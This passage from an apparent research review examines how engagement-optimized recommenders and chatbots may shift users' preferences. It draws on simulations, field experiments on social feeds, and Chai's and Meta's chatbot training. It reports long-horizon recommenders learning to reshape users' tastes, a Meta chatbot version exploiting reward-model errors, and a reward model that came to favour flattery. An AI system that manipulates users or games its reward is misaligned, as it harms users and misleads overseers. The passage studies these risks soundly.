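The items x_t are those the user chose under π. The formula measures how much less engaging the same items would have been to a person with the safe preferences. Suppose a user's taste moves from 130° to 270° and they then choose an item at 270°. The item scores 1 under the new taste and cos 140°, or −0.77, under the old one, which adds 1.77 to the distance. But an item at 200°, halfway between the two tastes, scores 0.34 under both and adds nothing. The measure depends on what the feed serves as well as on how far the user's taste has moved, so it can miss a large shift if the items suit both tastes equally well.

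The simulated users began with tastes clustered around 130°. They expected future feeds to resemble the current one, and their preferences tended to drift towards tastes that would make those feeds more engaging. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. They also made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80°, and less randomly still near 270°. Predictable users produce more engagement, so a recommender could gain by moving users' tastes to either point. With random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted mostly towards 80°, the nearer point.

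The researchers trained recommenders with γ at 0 (myopic) and at 0.99 (long-horizon). They trained some purely for engagement and others with a penalty for distance from the two safe shifts. With this distance formula, the penalty amounts to rewarding a weighted sum of engagement under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The weights were equal. The table gives each policy's total score by each set of preferences, when the researchers used the simulation's true rules for both training and evaluation ("oracle" access):

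| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy moved users' tastes into one small region, far from where they began. Users then found the recommended items very engaging, so the policy would rank first on engagement, but the same items had slightly negative value under their initial preferences.

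The penalty reversed the order of the scores but cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it leaves the penalized long-horizon policy below even the unpenalized myopic one. The penalized policy also scores higher by users' initial preferences than by their current ones. The researchers recognize the danger of favoring old tastes and say they would not want a system that works to keep preferences static. The improved safe-shift scores do not show that users were better off, because the researchers trained the policy on those same scores.

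The myopic policy without a penalty shifted users in the same direction as the long-horizon policy, but less strongly. By the distance formula, users' preferences ended 3.72 from where they started under the myopic policy and 7.57 under the long-horizon one. The myopic policy's training gave no credit for later engagement, so the shift was a side effect of showing users what engaged them at the time. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* found a compatible result in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation: removing the incentive to manipulate users' preferences did not guarantee safety in an unstable environment.

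A real company would have to rely on the learned network instead of the true rules. Policies trained with the network kept the same ranking. By initial preferences, the penalized long-horizon policy scored 5.61 and the unpenalized one −1.24. An auditor using the network would have ranked the policies correctly but underestimated the shift, because the network overestimated the harmful policy's scores. It estimated that the unpenalized policy in the table would score 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, when the true figures were −0.08 and −1.09.

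These results show that such a shift can happen and that a penalty can reduce it, but not how often it happens. The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. About half of their training data came from recommenders that picked lists at random, and the rest came mostly from uniform recommendations. This makes the effect of a random feed easier to learn than it would be from the logs of a platform that rarely recommends at random. The simulated users also had to choose something from every list. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who click less as their opinions drift, instead of assuming they are passive. It identifies conditions under which these users prefer the result despite consuming less content.

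### Which preferences should judge the change

The scores by current and initial preferences give opposite rankings of the two long-horizon policies, and no further measurement of engagement can settle which ranking to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal framework for this problem. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

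- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, which cover anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T gives the probability of each next world state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.
- R_θ is the score that the person would give to a step when in cognitive state θ.

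An ordinary decision process has one reward function, but here each version of the person can score the same step differently. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every version the person could become.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a believer, who rates further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, exposing him for H steps earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone earns 10H, so exposure scores higher when H is at least 3. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, but the believer would always want to see them.

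Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this moment-by-moment standard, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. They prove a general version of the result for a person with two possible reward functions, where one action always switches the person from one to the other irreversibly. If the long-run average reward after the switch exceeds the best average available without it, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. The same reasoning applies to the example of clips A and B, where the average is 0.9 after the switch and 0.5 without it, although users in that example convert by chance.

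Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. It can rule out influence that takes many steps and remove the reward for converting users slowly, but it can also leave out harms that appear later. A feed optimized for the short term may promote clickbait because people click on it today, while one with a longer horizon would account for the loss of trust that follows. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

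The paper compares eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Can favour turning people into higher scorers |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving the natural course |
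| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no departure from the natural course allowed | Often leaves little for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each step, with no planning ahead | Can still cause influence, and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | May permit only inaction |

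Judging a system by a user's initial preferences can still favour changing that user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant judged by his initial preferences will push him into poetry, and he will come to dislike the life it keeps pushing him to lead. Judging the assistant by his natural preferences gives the same result, because without it Derek would have kept his ambition. Both of the safe shifts from the 2022 paper can therefore favour changing a person in a way that the changed person rejects.

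Initial preferences are also hard to measure. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases within and across sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same case changed about 6–20% of the time, and more often for harder cases, even though no recommender was steering them. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied in ways that looked random. A designer who used one early answer as the baseline would count some of this variation as a preference shift, but averaging many answers could hide a real change of mind.

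The structure of the problem does not show which version of a person to trust either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired, scrolling on the sofa, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once nudged, she is energized and glad of it. Her scores and the rules for how she changes are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, so they must be judging by something that the scores do not include, such as which state of mind is better informed or how the change came about.

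ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is meant to avoid choosing. It permits a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, but it also forbids Diana's trainer from nudging her, because tired Diana objects. The paper's conclusion is that designers face a trade-off. They can restrict a system to changes that no version of the person would oppose, which often leaves it doing nothing, or they can decide for themselves which influence is acceptable and risk causing unacceptable influence.

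Kanwal and Tran reply in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that a criterion which inaction always satisfies will often recommend inaction, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable. They would let a system pursue the user's estimated well-being within limits on how the user may change. One limit, "inner coherence", caps the conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. It would count against a feed that leaves people craving clips they wish they didn't want. Another, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person, judging by their final preferences, not regret the course of events.

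Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. Bob the believer endorses what happened to him, so the change that prompted the worry passes the test. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, and in Bob's case those limits would have to rule out the change. Designers would still need to decide how much conflict or regret to tolerate, which brings back the value judgement that ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

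### Applying the three criteria

Both simulations contain preference shifts under the effect criterion, but whether those shifts are harmful depends on which preferences serve as the baseline. The polarized users click more, and neither simulation measures welfare except as engagement under some set of preferences. The unpenalized long-horizon policy does badly by users' initial or natural preferences, and the unpenalized myopic policy does moderately badly. By current preferences, both score higher than the penalized long-horizon policy.

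The incentive criterion flags the long-horizon recommenders in both simulations, since changing users raises the recommenders' training scores. It does not flag the myopic recommender, which also changed its users, because the benefit of a changed taste comes too late to count towards its score. These results depend on how an incentive is defined. An instrumental control incentive exists only if the change in the user helps the system earn reward. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition in their 2024 paper, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person develop differently from how they would under inaction. That definition includes accidental side effects, so it can flag a myopic system too, but it brings the incentive criterion close to the effect criterion.

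The Q-learning recommender has no intent on the belief-based reading of the intent criterion, because its table lists expected clicks and has no entries for opinions or for how posts change them. On the behaviour-based reading, the result again depends on whether the system includes the training process. If it does, the test is nearly the same as the one for exploitation, and the centrist user's results suggest that the recommender would meet it. The finished table alone would not adapt if users stopped becoming polarized.

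The 2022 recommenders are harder to classify. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues gave them estimates of each user's past and current preferences, and of the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The Q-learning table lacked this information about users' tastes. The unpenalized recommenders earned reward only for engagement, while the penalized ones also earned reward according to users' initial and natural preferences. Of all the recommenders in the two studies, the penalized ones, which were trained to limit preference shifts, came closest to having a represented aim about what their users want.

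## What experiments on live feeds show about changed preferences

Simulated users' tastes changed because researchers wrote rules that made them change. Experiments on real people have measured four outcomes: what a feed shows, how long people stay, what attitudes they hold, and what content they want later. Only the last is direct evidence that preferences changed. A feed can show angrier posts to people whose tastes haven't changed, and people can stay longer because the feed has become better at finding what they already liked.

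### What feeds show and how long people stay

In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm scored each post by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the algorithm's choices with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in a mixed order.

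Differences are given in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much scores usually vary. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Participants wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but wanted its political posts less (0.18 SD). Twitter had already found in internal A/B tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. People therefore spent more time on a feed whose political posts they valued less, so extra time is poor evidence that they want more of what kept them there. The audit looked at each user's feed at a single point in time, so it can't show whether what they wanted had changed.

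Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok to remove personalization for some users. From February to December 2023, about two million users received randomly drawn posts while six million kept the usual feed. The analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. In the first month, those with random posts spent 35% less time on the platform, down about two and a half hours from nearly seven. They also saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, as scored by a Google classifier for rude and disrespectful language.

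Kalra's experiment tested the random-feed baseline from Carroll and colleagues' simulation on real users, who could leave, unlike the simulated ones. In Kalra's survey, the most affected users reported spending more time on other platforms, so the random feed did not show how their tastes would develop without any recommender.

People's choices can also change simply because their options do. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage, and picked each one after the first from four recommendations. A balanced version of the site recommended two videos from each side, while a slanted version recommended three that agreed with the video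 just watched and one that didn't.

Conservatives shown the slanted version chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives shown the balanced one, and liberals chose them 6 points more often. Picking at random from the slanted lists would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so these choices are not evidence that anyone's tastes had changed. The slant also increased viewing time by 7.3 minutes for one group of moderates and reduced it by 4.9 minutes for another, when the average session lasted 23 minutes.

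### Attitudes

Liu and colleagues could reliably detect changes in policy attitudes as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of their estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in the same minimum-wage experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned some participants to increasingly extreme videos and again found no substantial effect. These results are evidence against the idea that a slanted feed quickly radicalizes most viewers, but they don't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small, susceptible group.

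In a ten-day experiment on X (formerly Twitter), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 consenting users to show more or fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that exposure to these posts influenced affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party relative to one's own, and immediately increased anger and sadness. Milli and colleagues note that moving such posts down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. The experiment shows that a feed's contents can change how people feel, but it does not show that the platform's own objective would produce the same change, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

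Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the platform's algorithm as it was. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample has 4,965 people, of whom roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. This made it possible to estimate separately what happens when people switch the algorithm on and when they switch it off:

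| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (SD) | Switching it off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | 0.17 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Participants who switched the algorithm on became, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The effects appear to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the platform owner's preferences as well as on what users engage with, so the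 conservative direction can't be attributed to engagement ranking alone.

The second column of results agrees with earlier experiments. When researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election, political attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that substantially reduced what users saw from politically like-minded sources and also found no evidence that this content had been polarizing them. Gauthier and colleagues argue that switching an algorithm off is a weak test of its effects, because some of them may persist afterward.

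### Content that people want later

The researchers trace the lasting effect to the accounts people follow. Following an account is a request to see its future posts, so it is the closest measure in these studies of what people want later. Among the 556 users who began on the chronological feed and let the researchers collect their lists of followed accounts, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of users who had been exposed to the algorithm also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had not. The extra posts came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so they would keep arriving with the algorithm switched off.

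However, a person might follow a new account because the algorithm showed them something that suited a taste they already had. The evidence that the change lasts is also indirect. It comes from a different group, people who started with the algorithm on and kept following the same accounts after switching it off. Continuing to follow an account takes no action, so it shows less about what someone wants than choosing to follow it did. The two groups may also differ in unobserved ways, such as how much they want to control what they see.

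Kalra reads the Indian experiment as evidence that tastes are stable. Users with random feeds saw fewer toxic posts, but were 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. Those who had previously seen very little toxic content now saw about 13 such posts a month instead of 10, and did not share more of them. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between users with random feeds and the control group, and it was precise enough to rule out a difference as small as 5 percentage points.

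Kalra's statistical model assumes that each user's preferences are fixed, so it cannot test whether they change. The experiment also began with people who had already used the personalized feed. If that feed had helped to form a taste for hostile posts, the taste could persist once the feed became random, just as X users kept the accounts they followed. Stable tastes after an algorithm is removed therefore do not show whether the algorithm helped to form them. Researchers would have to follow people from their first day on a platform to find out.

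### Attributing a change to the recommender

Even a clear rise in demand for some kind of content has more than one explanation. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a large Chinese short-video app in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to sleep, and for one week the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each user could get at most one boosted clip. In a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% in the group assigned to the campaign, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

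Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender detecting existing demand. The app had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Their responses to the clips provided that missing data, and the recommender then showed them more videos of that kind. On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same while their feeds changed. But if the clips had created the taste, the recommender would have detected it from the same responses, so the data would look much the same. The experiment establishes that the campaign caused the extra use, but it is less certain whether the demand existed beforehand.

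*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) supports the first explanation in another setting. Its field experiment on film recommendations found that much of the recommendations' influence came from giving people information about the films. Someone who watches more Korean thrillers after learning that they exist has changed their beliefs and behaviour, but their preferences may be the same as before.

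Users' preferences also change for other reasons, such as aging, moving or following the news. Random assignment accounts for this on average, because both groups change in the same ways. It does not identify which individuals the feed changed, and it cannot measure any changes the feed caused in the years before the experiment.

Creators are harder to account for, because they adapt to whatever an algorithm rewards and their new posts reach everyone. If engagement ranking leads creators to write angrier posts, the chronological feed gets angrier too, and comparing the two feeds misses that part of the effect. Kalra's experiment changed the feeds of only 1% of users, which kept creators' incentives constant. This made the comparison cleaner but excluded any effect that works through creators.

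Limited access to platforms constrains all of this work. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, so they had to rely on most participants to report which feed they had used, and could not have known if X changed its algorithm during the study. Luo and colleagues worked with the platform they studied, but it did not tell them how large the ranking boost was. Carroll and colleagues point out that when Twitter published parts of its algorithm in 2023, it withheld the model weights, which matter most for an audit of manipulation. Companies also have little reason to help, since a study that found manipulation would damage them.

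### Platforms that train for long-term engagement

The feeds in these experiments mostly ranked posts by how users were expected to behave soon after seeing them. Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post. The Chinese app weighted predictions of viewing time, likes and shares, and the Indian app learned from past engagement which posts would keep a user online. None of these descriptions includes the planning over many steps that made changing users worthwhile in the simulations, so the null results are weak evidence about what a long-horizon recommender would do. A/B tests could still have favoured rankings that change users, because platforms use these tests to find the ranking that brings the most users back, as Milli and colleagues note.

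Training for longer-term results is also documented at platforms other than YouTube. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* argues that no single signal captures a user's long-term value to the platform, so Pinterest's method combines several later behaviours into its training reward. The paper also cites work at Netflix on a reward meant to reflect long-term satisfaction. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender that ranks items higher when it predicts that the user will save them and come back to them. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues observed that several platforms, including Meta's, seemed to be considering more powerful reinforcement learning for long-term measures.

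These methods are simpler than the simulated planners. They generally pick a behaviour that predicts return visits and reward the recommender for producing it. But they still give today's recommendation credit for what the user does later. An item earns that credit whether it brings someone back by satisfying an existing taste or by creating a new one that the platform can easily satisfy. The higher retention in Pinterest's A/B test is consistent with either.

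### The three criteria on live feeds

Under the effect criterion, the case against X's algorithm is strongest, because random assignment shows that it changed some users' opinions and which accounts they chose to see, compared with a chronological feed on the same platform. Whether the change was harmful is a separate question. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, and someone who now follows a conservative activist may be glad to have found them. If the standard is what people say they want, the audit of Twitter counts against its political recommendations, but that finding is about what the feed showed and would hold even if no user had changed.

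An engagement objective gives a recommender an incentive to show whatever holds attention, which on Twitter included hostile posts. But the incentive criterion is met only if the recommender gains from changing the user. Long-term rewards such as Pinterest's could meet it if some tastes bring people back more often than others do. No experiment described here measured whether a change in users' tastes made them engage more afterward.

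The sleep campaign shows how little an outside observer can settle with the intent criterion. The company publicly aimed to reduce late-night use, but late-night use rose. The published description of the recommender does not mention keeping people awake or making them want celebrity videos, so there is no evidence that the system represented either as an aim. The recommender did adapt to users' responses, as the behaviour-based reading requires of a system that acts on purpose. But adapting to what people respond to is different from acting to change it, and only a simulation can supply the unresponsive users needed to distinguish them.

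## Chatbots trained for engagement at Chai and Meta

A feed chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it for engagement can change its wording, its tone and how often it asks questions. Teams at Chai Research and Meta have published detailed accounts of training chatbots this way on live users. Their papers document what the training encouraged the chatbots to do and how people behaved in response. Neither team measured whether users' preferences changed, and neither reported manipulation.

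### Chai's reward model

Chai Research runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how they made those chatbots more engaging. They started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland.

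Paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers took labels from users' behaviour. One label counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, only the first eight would count as engaging, regardless of why the user left. Other labels recorded whether the user asked for a different version of the reply (a "retry") and how many stars the user gave it.

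The researchers then trained a reward model, which predicts how well people would rate or respond to an output, on up to 24 million labelled replies. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights stayed the same, but this kind of selection can greatly change what users read. Suppose a quarter of drafts end with a question and the reward model always scores those highest. The chance that none of the four drafts ends with a question is 0.75⁴, or 32%, so 68% of the replies users see would end with one. With 16 drafts, the figure would be 99%. In Chai's tests, conversations got longer with more drafts, but the researchers kept to four because of the extra cost and delay.

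They A/B tested each reward model by comparing average conversation length with and without it, usually over twelve hours. Models that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. This test measured retention, the share of users who were active on a given day after their first conversation.

Irvine and colleagues reported conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, but these gains did not come from the same system. One 30-day test compared three reward models with no reward model:

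| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention. The model that predicted retries hardly changed conversation length but raised retention twice as much. Since a retry is close to a complaint about a particular reply, much of the retention gain may have come from showing people fewer replies they disliked.

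The length measure also leaves out any effect on people who exchanged thousands of messages with a character. Half of the conversations on the platform had ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000. These rare cases made the average unstable, so the researchers calculated it only from conversations of up to 100 messages.

### Meta's development cycle

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) described a more elaborate process at Meta, for AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers built 15 versions of a chatbot from Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

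Their stated goal was to improve two measures of engagement. Breadth is how regularly users take part, averaged over everyone in the test. Depth is how much people use the product, such as how many messages they send, averaged over those who use it at all. Training cannot adjust a model's weights directly to raise these numbers, because no formula connects a small change in the weights to how many people come back next week. The team therefore trained reward models to estimate which replies would be more engaging, and repeated a multi-step cycle for each new version.

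After each release, the team began the next cycle by sampling recent conversations, removing those that failed privacy and safety checks, and adjusting the mix. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% had to be the first turn of a conversation. The team also balanced short and long conversations, to serve new users and support what they called "power user retention". When they picked the prompts with the lowest average reward scores, believing these to be the hardest, they accidentally selected role-play and romantic prompts four times too often, because long conversations tend to score lower. They switched to prompts where the scores of different replies varied most.

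Next, trained annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. A preference model learned from the rankings to give each reply a score *r*. It estimates the chance that annotators prefer reply A to reply B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Annotators are expected to prefer a reply that scores one point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88% of the time. These scores were the main reward in training. The model learns the annotators' judgement of what is engaging, which may differ from what keeps users talking.

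Other models predicted how real users would behave, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Meta used these two predictions as additional scores in rejection sampling, where a model wrote several replies for each sampled conversation and the best one entered the training data if it scored above a threshold. Chai's app selected replies in a similar way, but only while the user waited. Meta trained its next chatbot on the selected replies, so it learned to write such replies without a reward model.

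The team then fine-tuned Llama on these replies, along with safety examples and other data, and finished with reinforcement learning. In the method they settled on, the chatbot writes several replies to the same conversation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This method optimizes only the next reply, so it doesn't reward the chatbot for steering a conversation towards a later turn.

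The team used an A/B test on live users to help make the final release decision. They usually gave the new version to 10% of users and compared them over seven days with another 10% who kept the old one. This was the first step in the process to use actual engagement rather than a prediction of it.

Each deployed version also supplied conversations for training the next. In one test, the team trained one copy of the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's conversations and another on prompts from earlier versions. Training on the latest prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The change in the data between versions is a form of auto-induced distributional shift, though not necessarily a preference shift. Conversations contain the chatbot's own earlier replies, so the data change with each version even if users want the same things.

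### Results and overfitting

The table shows how each version released after the launch changed engagement compared with the version it replaced. The last two columns show how often a reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's, in users' conversations and in internal ones. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model wins, user conversations | Reward-model wins, internal conversations |
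|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (n.s.) | +3.5% (n.s.) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% (n.s.) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (n.s.) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (n.s.) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues summarise the results by saying that seven of eight versions improved engagement. Seven improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, and only four of those had statistically significant gains on both. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

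Some of the gains came from new features. The researchers credit much of version 10's improvement to letting characters send images without being asked. Depth is harder to interpret than breadth because it leaves out people who did not use the product during the test. If a new version drove away some occasional users, average depth could rise even if nobody used the product more.

Version 12 did worse despite the highest reward-model score on users' conversations. The researchers concluded that training had overfitted, meaning the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the reward model instead of becoming more engaging. They decided that later versions should win less than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%. They report that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but in their own table version 14 won 68.1% on users' conversations, and it had the largest gain in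 breadth. Version 11 also did well at 66.5%. The gap between the two reward-model columns is a better warning sign in these data. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version, though one failure is little evidence for any rule.

Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where the chatbot tends to be flattering, so a model of user behaviour trained on thumbs-up learned to reward flattery. It also undervalued clarifying questions, because users tended to wait for the final answer before reacting. For these reasons, and because of version 12, the team used the behaviour models only to rank replies in rejection sampling, not in reinforcement learning. This removed some sources of error, but training still favoured engaging replies because the annotators were also ranking replies by how engaging they were. The team found that the preference model's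 scores correlated highly with predictions of whether users would continue the conversation.

Changing the reward does not always remove a behaviour either. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot imitating and then exaggerating the style of the conversation histories.

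Their other safeguards included automatic safety filters, human review of uncertain or reported characters, and adversarial testing before each release. They also tracked refusals, preachy replies and failures to follow a character's instructions. Those failures fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The published metrics do not cover reliance on the chatbot or changes in what users want. The check against overfitting compares predicted engagement with real engagement, so it would not detect a change in users that made them engage more.

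### What developers of general assistants say they optimize

The companies behind the best-known general assistants describe different goals. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), in which OpenAI announced plans to test advertising, made the commitment more explicit: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI later said that its advertising test put these principles into practice.

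The 2025 statement adds that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more suspicious of this measure. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company says it decided not to show advertisements because they would create an incentive to increase the time people spend and how often they return. It argues that neither necessarily matches being helpful, since the most useful conversation may be short.

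People may return to a product because it is useful or because they are growing dependent on it, so the two companies' positions are compatible. The incentive criterion depends on whether a company trains or selects models to increase return visits, which OpenAI does not specify in its statement. Even without advertisements, both companies have a commercial reason to increase return visits, because they sell subscriptions and earn more when people keep paying.

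*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and the company also uses it in training. It states that Claude should avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance when this is not in a person's genuine interest, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. This standard resembles Kanwal and Tran's "reflective endorsement" and has the same difficulty, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may endorse the dependence.

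These documents state intentions, and none reports how training affected the time users spent, their return visits or their preferences. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match their description. The documents show that OpenAI and Anthropic reject time spent as a goal, but they are weaker evidence about training than the experiments Chai and Meta published.

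### The three criteria on chatbots trained for engagement

Nobody at Chai or Meta collected the evidence needed to judge these chatbots by the effect criterion. As with feeds, longer or more frequent use does not by itself show that preferences changed. At Chai, the retention gap between users with and without a reward model widened over the 30 days. Users with the reward model could have grown more attached to the chatbot, but the gap would also widen if better replies led slightly fewer people to quit each day.

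Under the incentive criterion, the training methods differ from the A/B tests. Chai's reward model covers the next few messages and Meta's reinforcement learning covers a single reply, so neither rewards a chatbot for creating tastes that raise engagement a week later. The A/B tests cover a longer period and can favour a chatbot that changes its users, much as the outer loop favoured recommenders that did so in the news simulation. The length of the test limits this effect. At Meta, a version gains only from changes that happen and raise engagement within seven days. Slower changes in taste will be present in both groups when the next version is tested, and will favour whichever chatbot better satisfies the new tastes. Chai's 30-day test left more room for this incentive because it followed new users who kept the same system throughout.

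Developers can also train chatbots for longer-term retention, rather than only measuring it in release tests. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that reads a conversation and predicts whether the user will send another message within three days. Given one user who returned and one who did not, it ranks the returning user higher about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper also compares the method's predictions with actual seven-day retention for 43 pairs of chatbot strategies from 16 live experiments. Rewarding a chatbot based on these predictions would raise the same concern as Pinterest's long-term rewards.

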